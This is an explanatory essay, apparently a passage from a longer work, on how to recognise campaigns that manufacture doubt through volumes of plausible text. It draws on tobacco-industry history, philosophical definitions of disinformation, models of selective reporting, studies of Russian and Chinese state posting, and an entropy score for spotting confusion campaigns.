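# Measuring manufactured doubt: how to detect campaigns that confuse people by volume of plausible text

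## What manufactured doubt is and how it differs from persuasion

Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that someone deliberately creates about a well-supported finding because it serves their interest. The standard example is the American cigarette industry's response to the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. The often-quoted line "Doubt is our product" comes from a 1969 document in the files of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. *The science of spin* lists other cases, including asbestos firms and mesothelioma, drug companies and opioid addiction, and the National Football League and brain injury. The practice predates language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but these systems can now produce plausible prose on every side of a question at very little cost.

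The 1969 document was a proposal to print arguments about smoking and health in cigarette advertisements. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, a wiki entry on the document, names Robert Pittman, a brand marketing supervisor, as the probable author. The writer argued that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" about smoking and disease already in the public's mind, and also the way to create a controversy. Smokers who thought the experts still disagreed could keep smoking until the dispute was settled, without having to conclude that cigarettes were safe.

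The company wanted doubt as a first step, and hoped that people would then come to believe its own account. The same passage treats controversy as a chance to present "the real facts" as the company saw them, and the first objective in a neighbouring document in the archive is to rid millions of people of the "false conviction" that smoking causes lung cancer. The role of doubt is clearer in a 1972 memo by Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm. He called the industry's approach over the previous twenty years a "holding strategy" and said it was never intended as "a vehicle for victory". *Tobacco Explained* (Bates and Rowell, 2004) quotes him as saying that the strategy's first element was to create doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it".

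Persuasion is an intentional effort to move beliefs, attitudes or behaviour in a chosen direction. Panzer's industry only needed people not to reach a conclusion, or to abandon one they had already reached, and what they believed instead mattered much less. A campaign with that aim can use explanations that compete with each other. It can blame lung cancer on a virus, air pollution and bird keeping, whereas someone trying to convince the public that a virus is the cause would not help his case by also blaming the other two.

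### Ignorance that someone makes

Agnotology is the study of how people produce and maintain ignorance. The historian Robert Proctor made the term known through *Agnotology* (2008), a volume he edited with Londa Schiebinger. His opening chapter divides ignorance into three kinds, though he admits the division is somewhat arbitrary.

The most familiar kind of ignorance is the native state, which covers what nobody has found out yet, such as what came before the Big Bang. Scientists welcome it because it gives them questions to study. Another kind comes from selection. When people look in one place they neglect others, and some of the knowledge they pass over is lost for good. Schiebinger's example is the plants that women in the colonies used to prevent or end pregnancies. European ships brought home the potato and quinine but not the knowledge of these plants, and perhaps nobody ever decided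 to leave it behind. The last kind, which includes manufactured doubt, is ignorance as a "strategic ploy" that someone creates and maintains because it is useful to them.

Manufactured doubt is only part of that last kind, because Proctor also puts secrets there, from military research to the formula for Coca-Cola. Secrecy withholds information, whereas manufactured doubt adds more of it. Someone looking for the cause of lung cancer in 1964 could find the US Surgeon General's report, which named cigarettes, alongside a steady supply of articles about other possible causes. So a search for missing or suppressed documents, which might reveal censorship, will not find this sort of campaign.

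Investigators also cannot tell from ignorance alone what caused it. If a survey finds that most people do not know that smoking causes bladder cancer, it may be because nobody told them, journalists found other cancers more interesting, or a company worked to keep it from them. Proctor concedes that the line between deliberate and inadvertent neglect is not always clear. The tobacco companies' purpose is on record because lawsuits and whistleblowers brought out thousands of internal documents. In 2006 a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had carried out a "massive 50-year scheme to defraud the public" (quoted in *Conspiring to Fight Science*). Most investigators of a live campaign have little more than the published text.

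### Misleading people without saying anything false

The usual word for what such campaigns publish is disinformation, but most definitions of it fit the tobacco case badly. A 2017 scheme, which the US cyber defence agency and the Council of Europe have both adopted, defines it as false information that someone knowingly shares to cause harm (El Mawas, 2025, *Information Hazards as Activity and Content*). According to *Fake News and Misinformation*, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and James Fetzer had already proposed much the same, requiring that the source believe the content is false and spread it to mislead. The Tobacco Institute sent hundreds of thousands of doctors a newsletter that included an item titled "Rare Fungus Infection Mimics Lung Cancer". An article like that can be accurate, and if it is, none of these definitions covers it.

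Don Fallis, another philosopher, loosened the requirement. He defines disinformation as content whose function is to mislead, meaning roughly that it exists or keeps circulating because it tends to produce false or unwarranted beliefs, so true statements can also qualify. The philosopher Mona Simion (2024), in *Knowledge and Disinformation*, goes further and requires neither intention, function nor falsehood. For her, content is disinformation in a given context if, under normal conditions, it is disposed to generate or increase ignorance there. Ignorance includes false belief, loss of knowledge, and loss of confidence that a person was entitled to have.

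Simion's main example is a village journalist who is far too impressed by any scientific disagreement. He reports on local television that scientists disagree about climate change and the safety of vaccines. This is true, since a few isolated scientists do dissent, and he doesn't want to mislead anyone. But his viewers then hesitate to believe an expert who tells them that vaccines are safe. Simion considers this a classic case of disinformation and thinks that any definition that leaves it out should be reworked.

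She also gives a version for a particular audience. A signal *r* carries disinformation for a person about a true proposition *p* if

Pr(*p* | *r*) < Pr(*p*),

that is, if *p* is less probable on the person's evidence once *r* is part of it. Suppose that the facts within a smoker's reach make it 95 percent probable that smoking causes lung cancer. She then reads that several professors dispute this, which is so, in an article that leaves out how few they are and who funds them. The probability on her evidence falls to 70 percent. She still has more reason to accept the finding than to reject it and she has picked up no false belief about smoking, but on Simion's test the article disinformed her.

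Causing false belief is only one of the methods on Simion's list. Content can also undercut a person's grounds for something she knows, merely lower her confidence, or use true sentences to suggest something false. It can induce what Simion calls epistemic anxiety by making far-fetched possibilities of error seem relevant, such as the possibility that a loving partner is just an excellent actor. A campaign that works by volume can use all of these methods without one sentence that a fact-checker could mark as false. This is why Simion criticizes detection tools such as Hoaxy, a platform for tracking online misinformation that defines its target as "false or inaccurate information". *On Conceptual Disinformation* (Simion and Kelp, 2026) goes further, claiming that clever campaigns do not use false content at all. The tobacco record does not support that claim, since the companies also issued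 flat denials for decades, but they clearly did not depend on falsehood.

One objection to so broad a definition is that it covers people who don't intend to mislead anyone. Rambod, Samadi and Eslami (2026) raise it in *Disinformation as weaponised ignorance*, using vaccine campaigns as their example. They cite studies from 2014 and 2017 in which, by their account, sceptical parents read accurate information about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and came away more convinced that it causes autism. If lowering someone's confidence in a truth were enough to make a message disinformation, careful public health messages would count whenever they backfired.

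The leaflet example is weaker than it looks. In the 2014 trial by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, correcting the autism claim did reduce belief in it, but it also reduced the intention to vaccinate among the parents most hostile to vaccines. The argument also gets Simion's probability wrong. That probability measures how strongly the facts within a person's reach support a claim, whether or not she responds to them properly. A parent who reads sound evidence and grows more suspicious has better evidence than before but is handling it badly, so Simion may not have to call the leaflet disinformation.

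A case that Simion credits to the philosopher Sandy Goldberg is a stronger objection. Everyone in a town wrongly believes that an honest woman is a habitual liar. When she says something true, her reputation is part of her neighbours' evidence, so they have reason to become less confident of what she said, and the inequality holds. Simion replies that people can disinform blamelessly, as they can do other bad things blamelessly. She adds that an accusation of disinforming may sound wrong only because the point was irrelevant to the conversation. That helps with a stray remark about the rain that happens to make it less likely that Mary has gone for a walk, but it does little for the honest woman, whose statement was relevant. By this definition, a campaign that ruins a health agency's reputation could, at the extreme, turn the agency's true statements into disinformation.

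Rambod and colleagues would repair the account by also requiring that the tendency to generate ignorance be part of a misleading function, which may come from someone's design, from effects that someone foresaw, or from a lasting benefit to someone. This condition excludes the health agency and the honest woman. It also excludes Simion's village journalist and an AI system that spreads vaccine falsehoods even though nobody wanted it to, which is a real drawback if the concern is the effect on the audience. And it brings back a difficulty that Simion's account avoids. Outsiders can seldom say with confidence what someone intended, which El Mawas calls the problem of opacity.

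Both conditions are useful, at different points in an investigation. Simion's is the better test for a text or a language model's output, because it depends only on the effect the words are liable to have on a reader. Calling something a confusion campaign is a more serious accusation and requires evidence of purpose. It means an organised effort to make people unsure, or to stop them looking for the truth, whatever they end up believing.

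### Four reasons to publish text in bulk

A mass of text can serve at least four purposes, including confusion and persuasion. During the 2017 French presidential election, someone circulated a fraudulent article claiming that Saudi Arabia was funding Emmanuel Macron. Whoever wrote it was trying to persuade voters, and succeeded if they believed the story or at least thought worse of Macron.

When a protest is gathering, officials may try to distract people by filling a local forum with cheerful posts about a public holiday. Researchers have documented this tactic in the Chinese government's posts. It succeeds if people talk about the holiday. Nobody has to believe anything new, and the protesters' complaint may be as credible as before.

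A factory owner whose plant has leaked solvent into a river might arrange for thirty articles, each giving a different explanation for the dead fish. Hardly anyone will believe any particular explanation, but he succeeds if the residents can no longer tell what killed the fish, or decide that finding out isn't worth the trouble.

The last purpose is money. A website owner may publish hundreds of generated articles a day on miracle cures, some for and some against, to sell the advertising beside them. Readers may well leave the site more confused than they came, but the owner gains nothing from their confusion and would publish accurate articles if those paid better.

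Each of these purposes requires measuring a different outcome: belief, attention, certainty or income. An investigator who measures the wrong one can conclude that a campaign was harmless when it did what its organisers wanted. A campaign can also have more than one purpose. Brown & Williamson wanted to confuse people and, if it could, persuade them, both in order to sell cigarettes. Investigators can rarely tell the purpose from a single article. The factory owner's seventeenth explanation, for example, looks like an honest attempt to persuade when read alone.

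Three more terms are common in this field. An influence operation is an organised, usually deceptive effort to affect public opinion or politics, whether by persuading, distracting or confusing people. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour, a phrase Facebook brought into use, means accounts that work together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. The term describes how the accounts behave, regardless of what they post or why, so it can apply to a network that posts only true statements, but it doesn't apply to a company that spreads doubt in its own advertisements, as Brown & Williamson planned to do. A persuasion evaluation tests how far a language model can, or will, change what a person or a simulated person believes or does.

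### What a measure of belief can miss

Proctor complained in 2008 that there were too few measures of ignorance, and asked for "agnometric indicators" that would show how many people do not know a given thing. He had to work with polls like a 1966 Harris poll, which found that fewer than half of American adults regarded smoking as a "major" cause of lung cancer. The rest could include people who rejected the finding, people who thought smoking was a minor cause, and people who had no idea. Measuring a campaign that aimed at doubt would require counting the last group separately.

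Averages can also hide the doubt a campaign creates. Suppose a hundred people rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that air pollution and not smoking causes most lung cancer. Before the campaign, eighty answer 0 and twenty answer 100. Afterwards, all hundred answer 20. The average is 20 both times, yet the eighty people who were sure of the right answer are no longer sure. The same could be true of every other false explanation on the questionnaire. A survey with the options yes, no and don't know can also miss such a change. If ten people say yes both before and after the campaign, while thirty move from no to don't know, a report on how many people accept the claim will show no change. Some people may even give the same answers as before but have stopped reading about lung cancer.

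## How doubt is produced, from tobacco research to generated text

By late 1953 at least five epidemiological studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and *Time* and *Reader's Digest* had reported the link. On 14 December the heads of most of the big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to work out a common response. They had avoided such meetings since a price-fixing conviction in 1939. John Hill of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton also attended. In sworn testimony for the case that Judge Kessler decided, the historian Allan Brandt later used Hill's papers to reconstruct what followed.

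The executives had in mind a committee to publicise health information for the industry. Hill thought a campaign that simply called the harms unproven would look self-interested, and advised them to sponsor research instead. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and announced it in January 1954 with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which ran in 448 newspapers and pledged support for research "into all phases of tobacco use and health". According to Brandt, the committee's research mainly concerned the basic mechanisms of cancer and had little or no bearing on whether cigarettes were dangerous.

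The sugar industry had already founded its own research body in 1943, and the tobacco committee hired that body's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

### The tobacco method

Robert Proctor calls the work the committee funded "decoy research". Galison and Proctor report in *How Industry Weaponizes Science and Sows Doubt to Serve Their Agenda* that the committee, which the companies renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, received $450 million between 1954 and the 1990s. Most of it went into fields such as virology, genetics and immunology. The scientists it supported published over 7,000 papers and went on to win at least ten Nobel Prizes. Some of them studied radon, carpet fumes or inherited susceptibility. These are respectable subjects, but together the papers suggested that something other than smoking was to blame.

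Scientists argued bitterly at the time about whether honest researchers should take the money. The journal *Science* interviewed scores of researchers for *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate*. Defenders said that the grants supported good, peer-reviewed work and came without conditions. Critics replied that even independent researchers risked helping the industry claim that there were scientific doubts about smoking. Both sides could be right, because Proctor agrees that the funders generally left the scientists alone and told them to publish whatever they wanted, but he thinks the bias lay in the choice of problems, so nobody could find it by reading a single paper.

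The companies also used the research as a reason to wait. Imperial Tobacco said that "research must go on and on". Anyone who objected seemed to be against research, which Galison calls a bad rhetorical position. In *Doubt Is Their Product*, the epidemiologist David Michaels describes the same tactic across many industries. Gilbert's (2009) review of the book summarises his complaint that businesses press for every bit of uncertainty to be explored before anyone makes a policy decision.

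Asking for more research is not suspicious in itself, so an investigator should look at what the speaker wants people to do in the meantime. In 1957 a study group convened by four American health bodies concluded that cigarettes were a cause of lung cancer "beyond reasonable doubt". The group wanted more research to clarify details, but it also thought the evidence was good enough to start public health measures.

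Hill's firm also needed experts. It rejected personal attacks on researchers as shortsighted. *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* (Brandt, 2007) describes how Hill instead had his staff look for scientists who were already sceptical, especially those who distrusted statistics or had another theory about the cause of cancer. Because these scientists already had doubts, the industry only had to find them and make them better known, not bribe them.

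With experts available, the companies could attack the details of unwelcome studies. As evidence against second-hand smoke accumulated, they ran campaigns for "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology". *The Science for Profit Model* describes one rule they promoted, to reject any evidence that showed a relative risk of two or less. A relative risk of two means that exposed people get the disease twice as often as others. Second-hand smoke has a relative risk of about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease, so the rule would have excluded the evidence of these harms, however many careful studies found it. Because the rule sounds like a general standard of quality, a reader would have to know these figures to recognize its purpose.

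Finally, the industry asked journalists for balance. From 1949 to 1987, a federal policy called the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to present controversial subjects in a balanced way. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that the industry used this policy to get its science on the air. In a passage that the study guide LitCharts quotes, they say that people took balance to mean "giving equal weight to both sides, rather than giving accurate weight".

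### Which tactics other industries used

Rebecca Goldberg and Laura Vandenberg described five campaigns in *Distract, delay, disrupt* (2019) and compared them in *The science of spin* (2021). The campaigns were those of the tobacco industry, the coal industry on black lung disease, the sugar industry on heart disease, the chemical company Syngenta on its herbicide atrazine, and the Marshall Institute (a think tank) and its associates on climate change. The table groups the 28 tactics they found by the number of campaigns with evidence that an organisation had used or planned to use each tactic.

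| Campaigns | Tactics |
|---|---|
| All five | Attacking study design; recruiting reputable supporters; misrepresenting data; using exaggerated or absolute language; influencing government and laws |
| Four | Suppressing incriminating information; publishing misleading literature; blaming other causes; dictating how to measure harm; exploiting scientific illiteracy; posing as a defender of health or truth |
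| Three | Holding one-sided conferences; avoiding or abusing peer review; hiding involvement; planning public relations; courting the mass media; making harm seem normal |
| Two | Invoking liberty or overregulation; exploiting victims' lack of money; swamping regulators; attacking opponents; appealing to emotion; abusing credentials; abusing requests for data; predicting disaster if the other side wins |
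| One | Altering the product to seem healthier (tobacco); questioning causation despite strong evidence (tobacco); attacking arguments nobody made (climate) |

Goldberg and Vandenberg consider the five universal tactics the most effective ones and the best sign that doubt is manufactured. Their evidence doesn't establish either point. They did not measure effects, so a tactic may be common only because it is easy. They also studied only campaigns that were already notorious. A tactic helps identify manufactured doubt only if honest organisations use it less often, and health charities also recruit famous supporters, criticise studies and lobby governments. The two researchers accept that many of the tactics have legitimate uses, and advise looking for several together and giving more weight to the worse ones, such as suppressing information. They also warn that it would be hard to build a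 case without internal documents.

### How honest studies can mislead

Misrepresenting data, one of the five universal tactics, includes selecting only the convenient results. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) built a mathematical model of how much damage someone could do just by selecting results, without inventing or distorting any.

In the model, an established treatment works half the time. A new one works somewhat more often, but nobody in the model knows whether it is somewhat better or somewhat worse. In each round, the scientists who favour the new treatment try it on a fixed number of patients and share their results with colleagues. Policy makers do no research. They start out sceptical, hear from some of the scientists, and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A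 propagandist who wants policy makers to reject the new treatment sees all the results and passes on only those in which it did badly.

Suppose that the new treatment works 60 percent of the time. For an even number of patients *n*, the chance that an honest study finds fewer than *n*/2 successes is

P(X < *n*/2) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × 0.6ⁱ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *n*/2 − 1,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* patients from *n*. With ten patients the chance is about 17 percent. With a hundred it is about 1.7 percent, or 2.7 percent if an exact tie also counts against the treatment. So if a hundred teams treat ten patients each, about 17 of them will honestly report more failures than successes. If the same thousand patients had taken part in ten studies of a hundred, there would be an 84 percent chance that the propagandist had nothing to send.

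Seventeen small, misleading studies can do a lot of harm. Suppose policy makers know that a treatment works either 60 or 40 percent of the time. Each success multiplies the odds that it works 60 percent of the time by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between total successes and total failures matters. An average study has six successes and four failures. The 17 misleading studies average about 3.6 successes and 6.4 failures, and together they have about 47 more failures than successes.

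Suppose a policy maker at first gives the new treatment a one in four chance of being better. She hears from ten of the scientists, which gives her a surplus of 20, but the propagandist's results turn that into a deficit of 27. She now gives the treatment a chance of less than one in 100,000. If she had heard from thirty scientists as well as the propagandist, she would have had a surplus of 13 and been about 98 percent sure that the new treatment is better.

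In simulations, Weatherall and colleagues found that for many parameter settings, policy makers were almost certain of the wrong answer when all the scientists had reached the right one. The propagandist did best when the treatments were hard to tell apart, studies were small, and policy makers listened to few scientists. Adding scientists often helped the propagandist if each policy maker still listened to the same number, because every new team was another possible source of misleading results.

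Checking facts doesn't protect against this. A fact-checker who looked up the 17 studies would find that each one exists, that the scientists did it properly, and that the propagandist reported it correctly. She would also need to know about the other 83, which she can't learn from the 17. A register of all trials would help, as would a review that pools every result.

A propagandist with a research budget can also produce his own misleading results, and in the model he does best by making his studies as small as possible. With a thousand patients, he could run a thousand one-patient studies and publish only the 400 or so in which the treatment failed, so that it seems never to work. But Weatherall and colleagues conclude that passing on other people's results is often more effective, as well as cheaper and harder to detect, when many scientists are working on a difficult problem.

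They also replaced the propagandist with a well-meaning journalist who reports one result from each side in every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than if they had seen two results picked at random. In the ten-patient example, two random studies give an average surplus of four successes, but the journalist's pair gives only about one, because it always includes a misleading study, however rare such studies are.

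The model's weak point is that its policy makers treat the propagandist's selection as if it were a random sample, even though Weatherall and colleagues say they "rationally update on all evidence available to them". Someone who knew that the propagandist forwards every failure, and that a hundred teams were at work, could draw the opposite conclusion from the same 17 studies, because a treatment that worked only 40 percent of the time would have given him about 63 to send. Few readers know either fact about an ongoing campaign, though, and Weatherall and colleagues leave more suspicious readers to future work.

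They also don't claim that a model can prove what happened with tobacco. The model shows that the method could have worked, and they rely on the historical record for the rest. When the propagandist wins, the model's policy makers end up convinced of a falsehood, which is persuasion rather than doubt. The slower learning under the "fair" journalist is closer to what Panzer's "holding strategy" required.

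### The firehose of falsehood

The propagandist in the model tells the truth and argues for one conclusion. *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model* (Paul and Matthews, 2016) describes an operation that does not have to do either. Paul and Matthews wrote the paper for RAND, an American policy research organisation, after Russia's annexation of Crimea.

The model has four features. Russian propaganda comes in high volume through many channels, from the television network RT to people paid to start arguments online. It is rapid and continuous. The propagandists have no commitment to truth, so a report may be accurate, distorted or made up, with doctored photographs if needed. They also have no commitment to consistency. RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016), an account of a talk by Christopher Paul, gives the example of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. After it was shot down over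 Ukraine, propagandists put out many competing explanations, questions and accusations.

Contradiction harms propagandists with many outlets less than it would harm someone arguing a single case, because most people see only a few of the stories, and the propagandists can watch which rumour catches on and then repeat it. If they want to confuse people, contradiction helps, as it helped the factory owner who gave thirty explanations for the dead fish. Paul adds that once most sources seem untrustworthy, people are likely to discount the few trustworthy ones too. The tobacco campaign may have had a similar side effect. *The Policy Dystopia Model* describes how uncritical reporting of the industry's "controversies" led some people to conclude that a scientific study could be found for any position.

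Paul and Matthews relied mostly on general research in experimental psychology, from which they drew four advantages of volume. A large number of messages can use up people's attention and bury an opposing message under disagreement. Using many channels makes a person more likely to see the message, and hearing it from several sources makes it more believable, especially if one of those sources seems similar to the person.

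This is reasonable support for the claim that repetition from many sources persuades people. It is much weaker support for the claim that a stream of contradictory stories confuses them, since an experiment in which several sources agree cannot show what happens when they disagree. The two claims need separate tests, but Paul moved between them in his talk, saying that volume is associated with persuasiveness and also that the Russians were trying to sow confusion and distrust over the long term. Even so, Matthews was still explaining the model to a Florida public broadcaster in February 2026, in WGCU News' *The 'Firehose of Falsehood Propaganda Model' that overwhelms facts with fiction*.

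### What cheap text changes

Producing doubt used to be expensive. By Proctor's figures, the Council for Tobacco Research spent up to $64,000 on each paper it supported. *The science of spin* lists other costs, such as ghostwriters, expert fees, conferences and public relations firms. Because of such costs, the European Environment Agency thought, in a chapter on second-hand smoke, that corporations might be expected to dominate this kind of activity. Language models remove some of these costs, and the older campaigns suggest which ones, though this is inferred from how the methods work, not measured in any recent campaign.

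Someone with 17 misleading studies can now have a hundred articles written about each. The articles can also differ in wording, headline, angle and supposed author, which may matter more than their number. In the simulations of Weatherall and colleagues, policy makers could count a study twice if it reached them from both a scientist and the propagandist, and the propagandist became less effective when the modellers ruled this out. Readers can avoid double counting if they recognise a study they have already seen. If varied retellings keep them from recognising it, and the policy maker in the example counts each of the 17 studies twice, she needs to hear from about 47 scientists to break even, instead of 24.

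Language models also make it easier to appear expert. Attacking a study's design used to require someone who knew about confounding and sample sizes, but a model can write such a critique of any paper in the tone of a specialist. It can do so in Polish or Hindi as easily as in English, so a campaign no longer needs a separate staff for each country. A firehose campaign saves money on paid commenters, and it hardly matters if the generated stories disagree, because this kind of campaign never needed consistency.

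However, generated text can bring back a risk that the tobacco companies mostly avoided with their decoy research. If the text cites a study or professor that doesn't exist, a fact-checker can find out. To avoid this, a campaign still needs real results to select from.

Making text cheaper to produce does not bring it readers. Publishing was already close to free before language models, since anyone could open a blog or a social media account, but most posts had a tiny audience. The "Frank Statement" reached the public because 448 newspapers printed it. A thousand articles on an unknown website would not reach as many people unless search engines or chatbots picked them up.

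Reputation is even harder to generate. Hill wanted scientists rather than advertisements because the public saw science as disinterested, and he needed real scientists whom a journalist could telephone. The tobacco industry evidently still thinks scientific reputation is worth paying for. *How the tobacco industry is renewing its assault on science*, by the anti-smoking group Truth Initiative, reports that companies have sponsored whole issues of prestigious journals and presented their research at tobacco control conferences.

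Political access also depends on people. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe how Philip Morris's "sand in the gears" strategy delayed an official US assessment of second-hand smoke by two and a half years, with help from Congressman Thomas Bliley. Easily produced text therefore helps most with three of the five tactics that all the industries shared (attacking studies, misrepresenting data and exaggerating) and much less with the other two, recruiting reputable supporters and influencing government. There may be an exception where officials have to read whatever the public sends them. Swamping a regulator, which Goldberg and Vandenberg found in only two of their five campaigns, requires no reputation and no readers beyond the staff who must deal with the submissions.

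## Inferring a campaign's aim from what it publishes

A collection of suspicious posts or articles gives some evidence of what their publisher hoped to achieve, because the four purposes described earlier (persuading, distracting, confusing and making money) call for different kinds of text. But people who aren't running any campaign produce each kind too.

| Aim | What the text should look like | Who else writes like this |
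|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | One claim, or several that fit together, repeated over time | Sincere advocates |
| Distraction | Posts on other subjects, surging when an unwelcome subject gets attention | Publicity offices; people enjoying a holiday |
| Confusion | Explanations of one event that cannot all be true, continuing after evidence has ruled some out | Journalists covering breaking news; scientists who disagree |
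| Profit | Whatever draws clicks that week, on any side | Popular newspapers |

To see these patterns, the investigator needs the publisher's whole output or a random sample of it, not a selection of the most striking articles. The patterns can also overlap. A defence lawyer may argue that his client was elsewhere, that the victim died naturally and that somebody else did it. These arguments conflict, but they all support acquittal. A campaign to clear a government or a company can do the same. It will look like confusion if the investigator codes the explanations, but like persuasion if the investigator codes whom they excuse.

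### Government posts that avoided argument

The Chinese government has long been reputed to get people to post comments online as if they were ordinary citizens. These people are nicknamed the "50-cent party", after a rumoured fee per post. Journalists and most academics thought they argued with the government's critics. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) say in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* that they had thought so too.

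Chinese internet users evidently agreed. King and colleagues sorted 128 posts whose writers had been accused by other users of working for the government into five categories. Taunts aimed at foreign countries made up 29 percent, and argumentative praise or criticism made up 36 percent. The rest were uncontroversial praise or suggestions (22 percent), factual reports (8 percent) and cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to heroes (5 percent). Two coders who independently sorted a separate set of 200 posts agreed on 93 percent of them.

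Until December 2014, nobody had ground truth, meaning cases whose real status is known. That month, an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in south-eastern China. Government workers had sent the office copies of their posts to show that they had done their assignments. King and colleagues extracted 43,757 posts from the emails. Almost all came from government agencies, and nothing in the archive suggested that anyone received 50 cents for them.

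A random sample of 200 of these posts contained no taunts or arguments. If even 5 percent of all the posts had been of these types, the chance of drawing none would have been 0.95²⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 28,000. The researchers then estimated each category's share of the whole set directly, without labelling each post, because a labeller that is nearly always right can still get the totals badly wrong. For example, a model that always predicts peace between any two countries would be right about 99.9 percent of the time but would count no wars. About 80 percent of the posts were cheerleading and 14 percent were uncontroversial praise or suggestions.

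Workers might have sent their office only the cheerful posts, so King and colleagues went to Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, and downloaded every post they could find from 498 accounts named in the emails. Of these 167,977 posts, 51 percent were cheerleading and 6 percent were argumentative.

To look beyond the leak, the researchers had to identify such accounts without using the content of their posts, which was what they wanted to study. They selected accounts that had commented on or forwarded a post by the local government's own account and had ten or fewer followers. In a random sample of 100 counties, 64 percent of these accounts' posts were cheerleading, 4 percent were taunts and 4 percent were arguments.

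These rules could also pick out sincere admirers of the local government, who would be cheerful too. So King and colleagues sent account holders private messages, posing as ordinary citizens, and asked whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for such work. Of the suspected government posters who replied, 59 percent said yes, as did 57 percent of the posters known from the leak, but only 19 percent of a comparison group of other Weibo users. The researchers conclude that everyone who replied in the suspected group was a government poster. This is too strong, because they withheld the sample sizes and failing to find a difference between two groups doesn't prove they are the same. But the large gap from the comparison group suggests that most of them were government posters.

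The study's best-known number, 448 million posts a year, is less secure. King and colleagues scaled the leaked posts up to about 154,000 a year for the whole district, or 0.531 per internet user. They applied this rate to roughly 20 million internet users in the surrounding province, which gave 10.65 million posts. But to get a rate for the rest of China, they divided those posts by a lower count of the province's users, 14.68 million, which raised the rate to 0.7255. If they had used the same count in both steps, the national total would have been about 328 million, and both totals assume that the one district is typical.

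None of this affects the finding that the posts were not arguments. King and colleagues infer that their purpose was to distract people from protests and other gatherings, and the timing gives this inference some support. On the day of deadly riots in Shanshan, in Xinjiang, the Zhanggong office reported that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development. The office's emails also told workers to guide public opinion during "emergency events". However, the largest burst, of more than 18,000 posts, came at the Qingming festival, when Chinese people honour the dead, and most of it praised martyrs and veterans. King and colleagues point out that officials regard the festival as a likely time for protests, but a propaganda office might well praise martyrs at Qingming even if it expected no protests.

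They accept that they can't establish the cause of every burst, since almost anything might count as the event that set it off. A stricter test would be to draw up a list of protests in advance, then compare how often a burst followed one with how often bursts occurred on ordinary days.

A detector trained on the accused posts would find argumentative nationalists and miss most of what the Zhanggong office produced.

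### Counting explanations that cannot all be true

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. The British government identified the poison as Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, and blamed Russia. In *Weaponising news*, Ramsay and Robertshaw studied all 735 articles that mentioned the case on the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik over the next four weeks. They went through the articles in order and found 138 narratives, counting a new one whenever an article explained the poisoning, or the motives of the people involved, in a way not already on their list.

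People often wrongly cite this number as a count of contradictory stories about the poisoning. The Russian embassy in London objected that the narratives were "separate points on various aspects" of the case, according to VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government. The embassy had an interest in saying so, but it was largely right. Thirty-two of the narratives concern how Britain and its allies responded. Two of these, that they rushed to blame Russia and that they were hysterical, could both be true. Eleven narratives came mainly from Western governments or critics of Russia. Only 16 concern what happened to the Skripals, and RT and Sputnik took some of those from British newspapers.

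Some of the narratives did contradict each other. Different articles claimed that the Novichok programme had never existed, that Russia had destroyed its stocks of Novichok, that the poison could have come from a British laboratory, and that the poisoning was a hoax. But 57 of the 138 narratives appeared only once, while the most common, that Russia was offering to cooperate and the West was refusing, appeared in 248 articles. So the two outlets repeated a few compatible messages very often, alongside many isolated theories.

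The same coverage can reasonably be read as an attempt to confuse, persuade or distract. In J-Source, a Canadian journalism site, Ramsay called the list as a whole "confusing and contradictory nonsense", but added that its one unifying thread was the assumption that Russia was innocent. This fits an attempt to persuade, because the defence lawyer argues the same way. DFRLab, a research group that tracks disinformation, described one early theory, which blamed British intelligence, as an attempt to distract attention from Britain's accusation (*Skripal Poisoning*, 2018).

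A better measure than the length of the list would take account of how evenly a publisher spreads its articles over the explanations. One candidate is normalised entropy. If *k* explanations are possible and a share *pᵢ* of the articles supports explanation *i*, the score is

*E* = −(Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*) / ln *k*,

where an explanation with no articles adds nothing to the sum. The score is 0 when every article gives the same explanation and 1 when the articles are evenly divided. Take the factory owner whose plant leaked solvent into a river, and suppose that there are four explanations for the dead fish. In the fourth week a laboratory finds the solvent in the fish. The local newspaper and the owner's websites each publish 40 articles in the first week and 40 in the fifth.

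| Publisher | Week | Solvent | Heat | Disease | Farm runoff | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Newspaper | 5 | 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Owner's websites | 1 | 1 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 0.86 |
| Owner's websites | 5 | 1 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 0.86 |

For the newspaper in week five, the sum is 0.925 ln 0.925 + 3 × 0.025 ln 0.025 = −0.349, and dividing 0.349 by ln 4, or 1.386, gives 0.25. In the first week the honest newspaper scores higher than the campaign. We can identify the owner's campaign because its score doesn't change when the evidence comes in.

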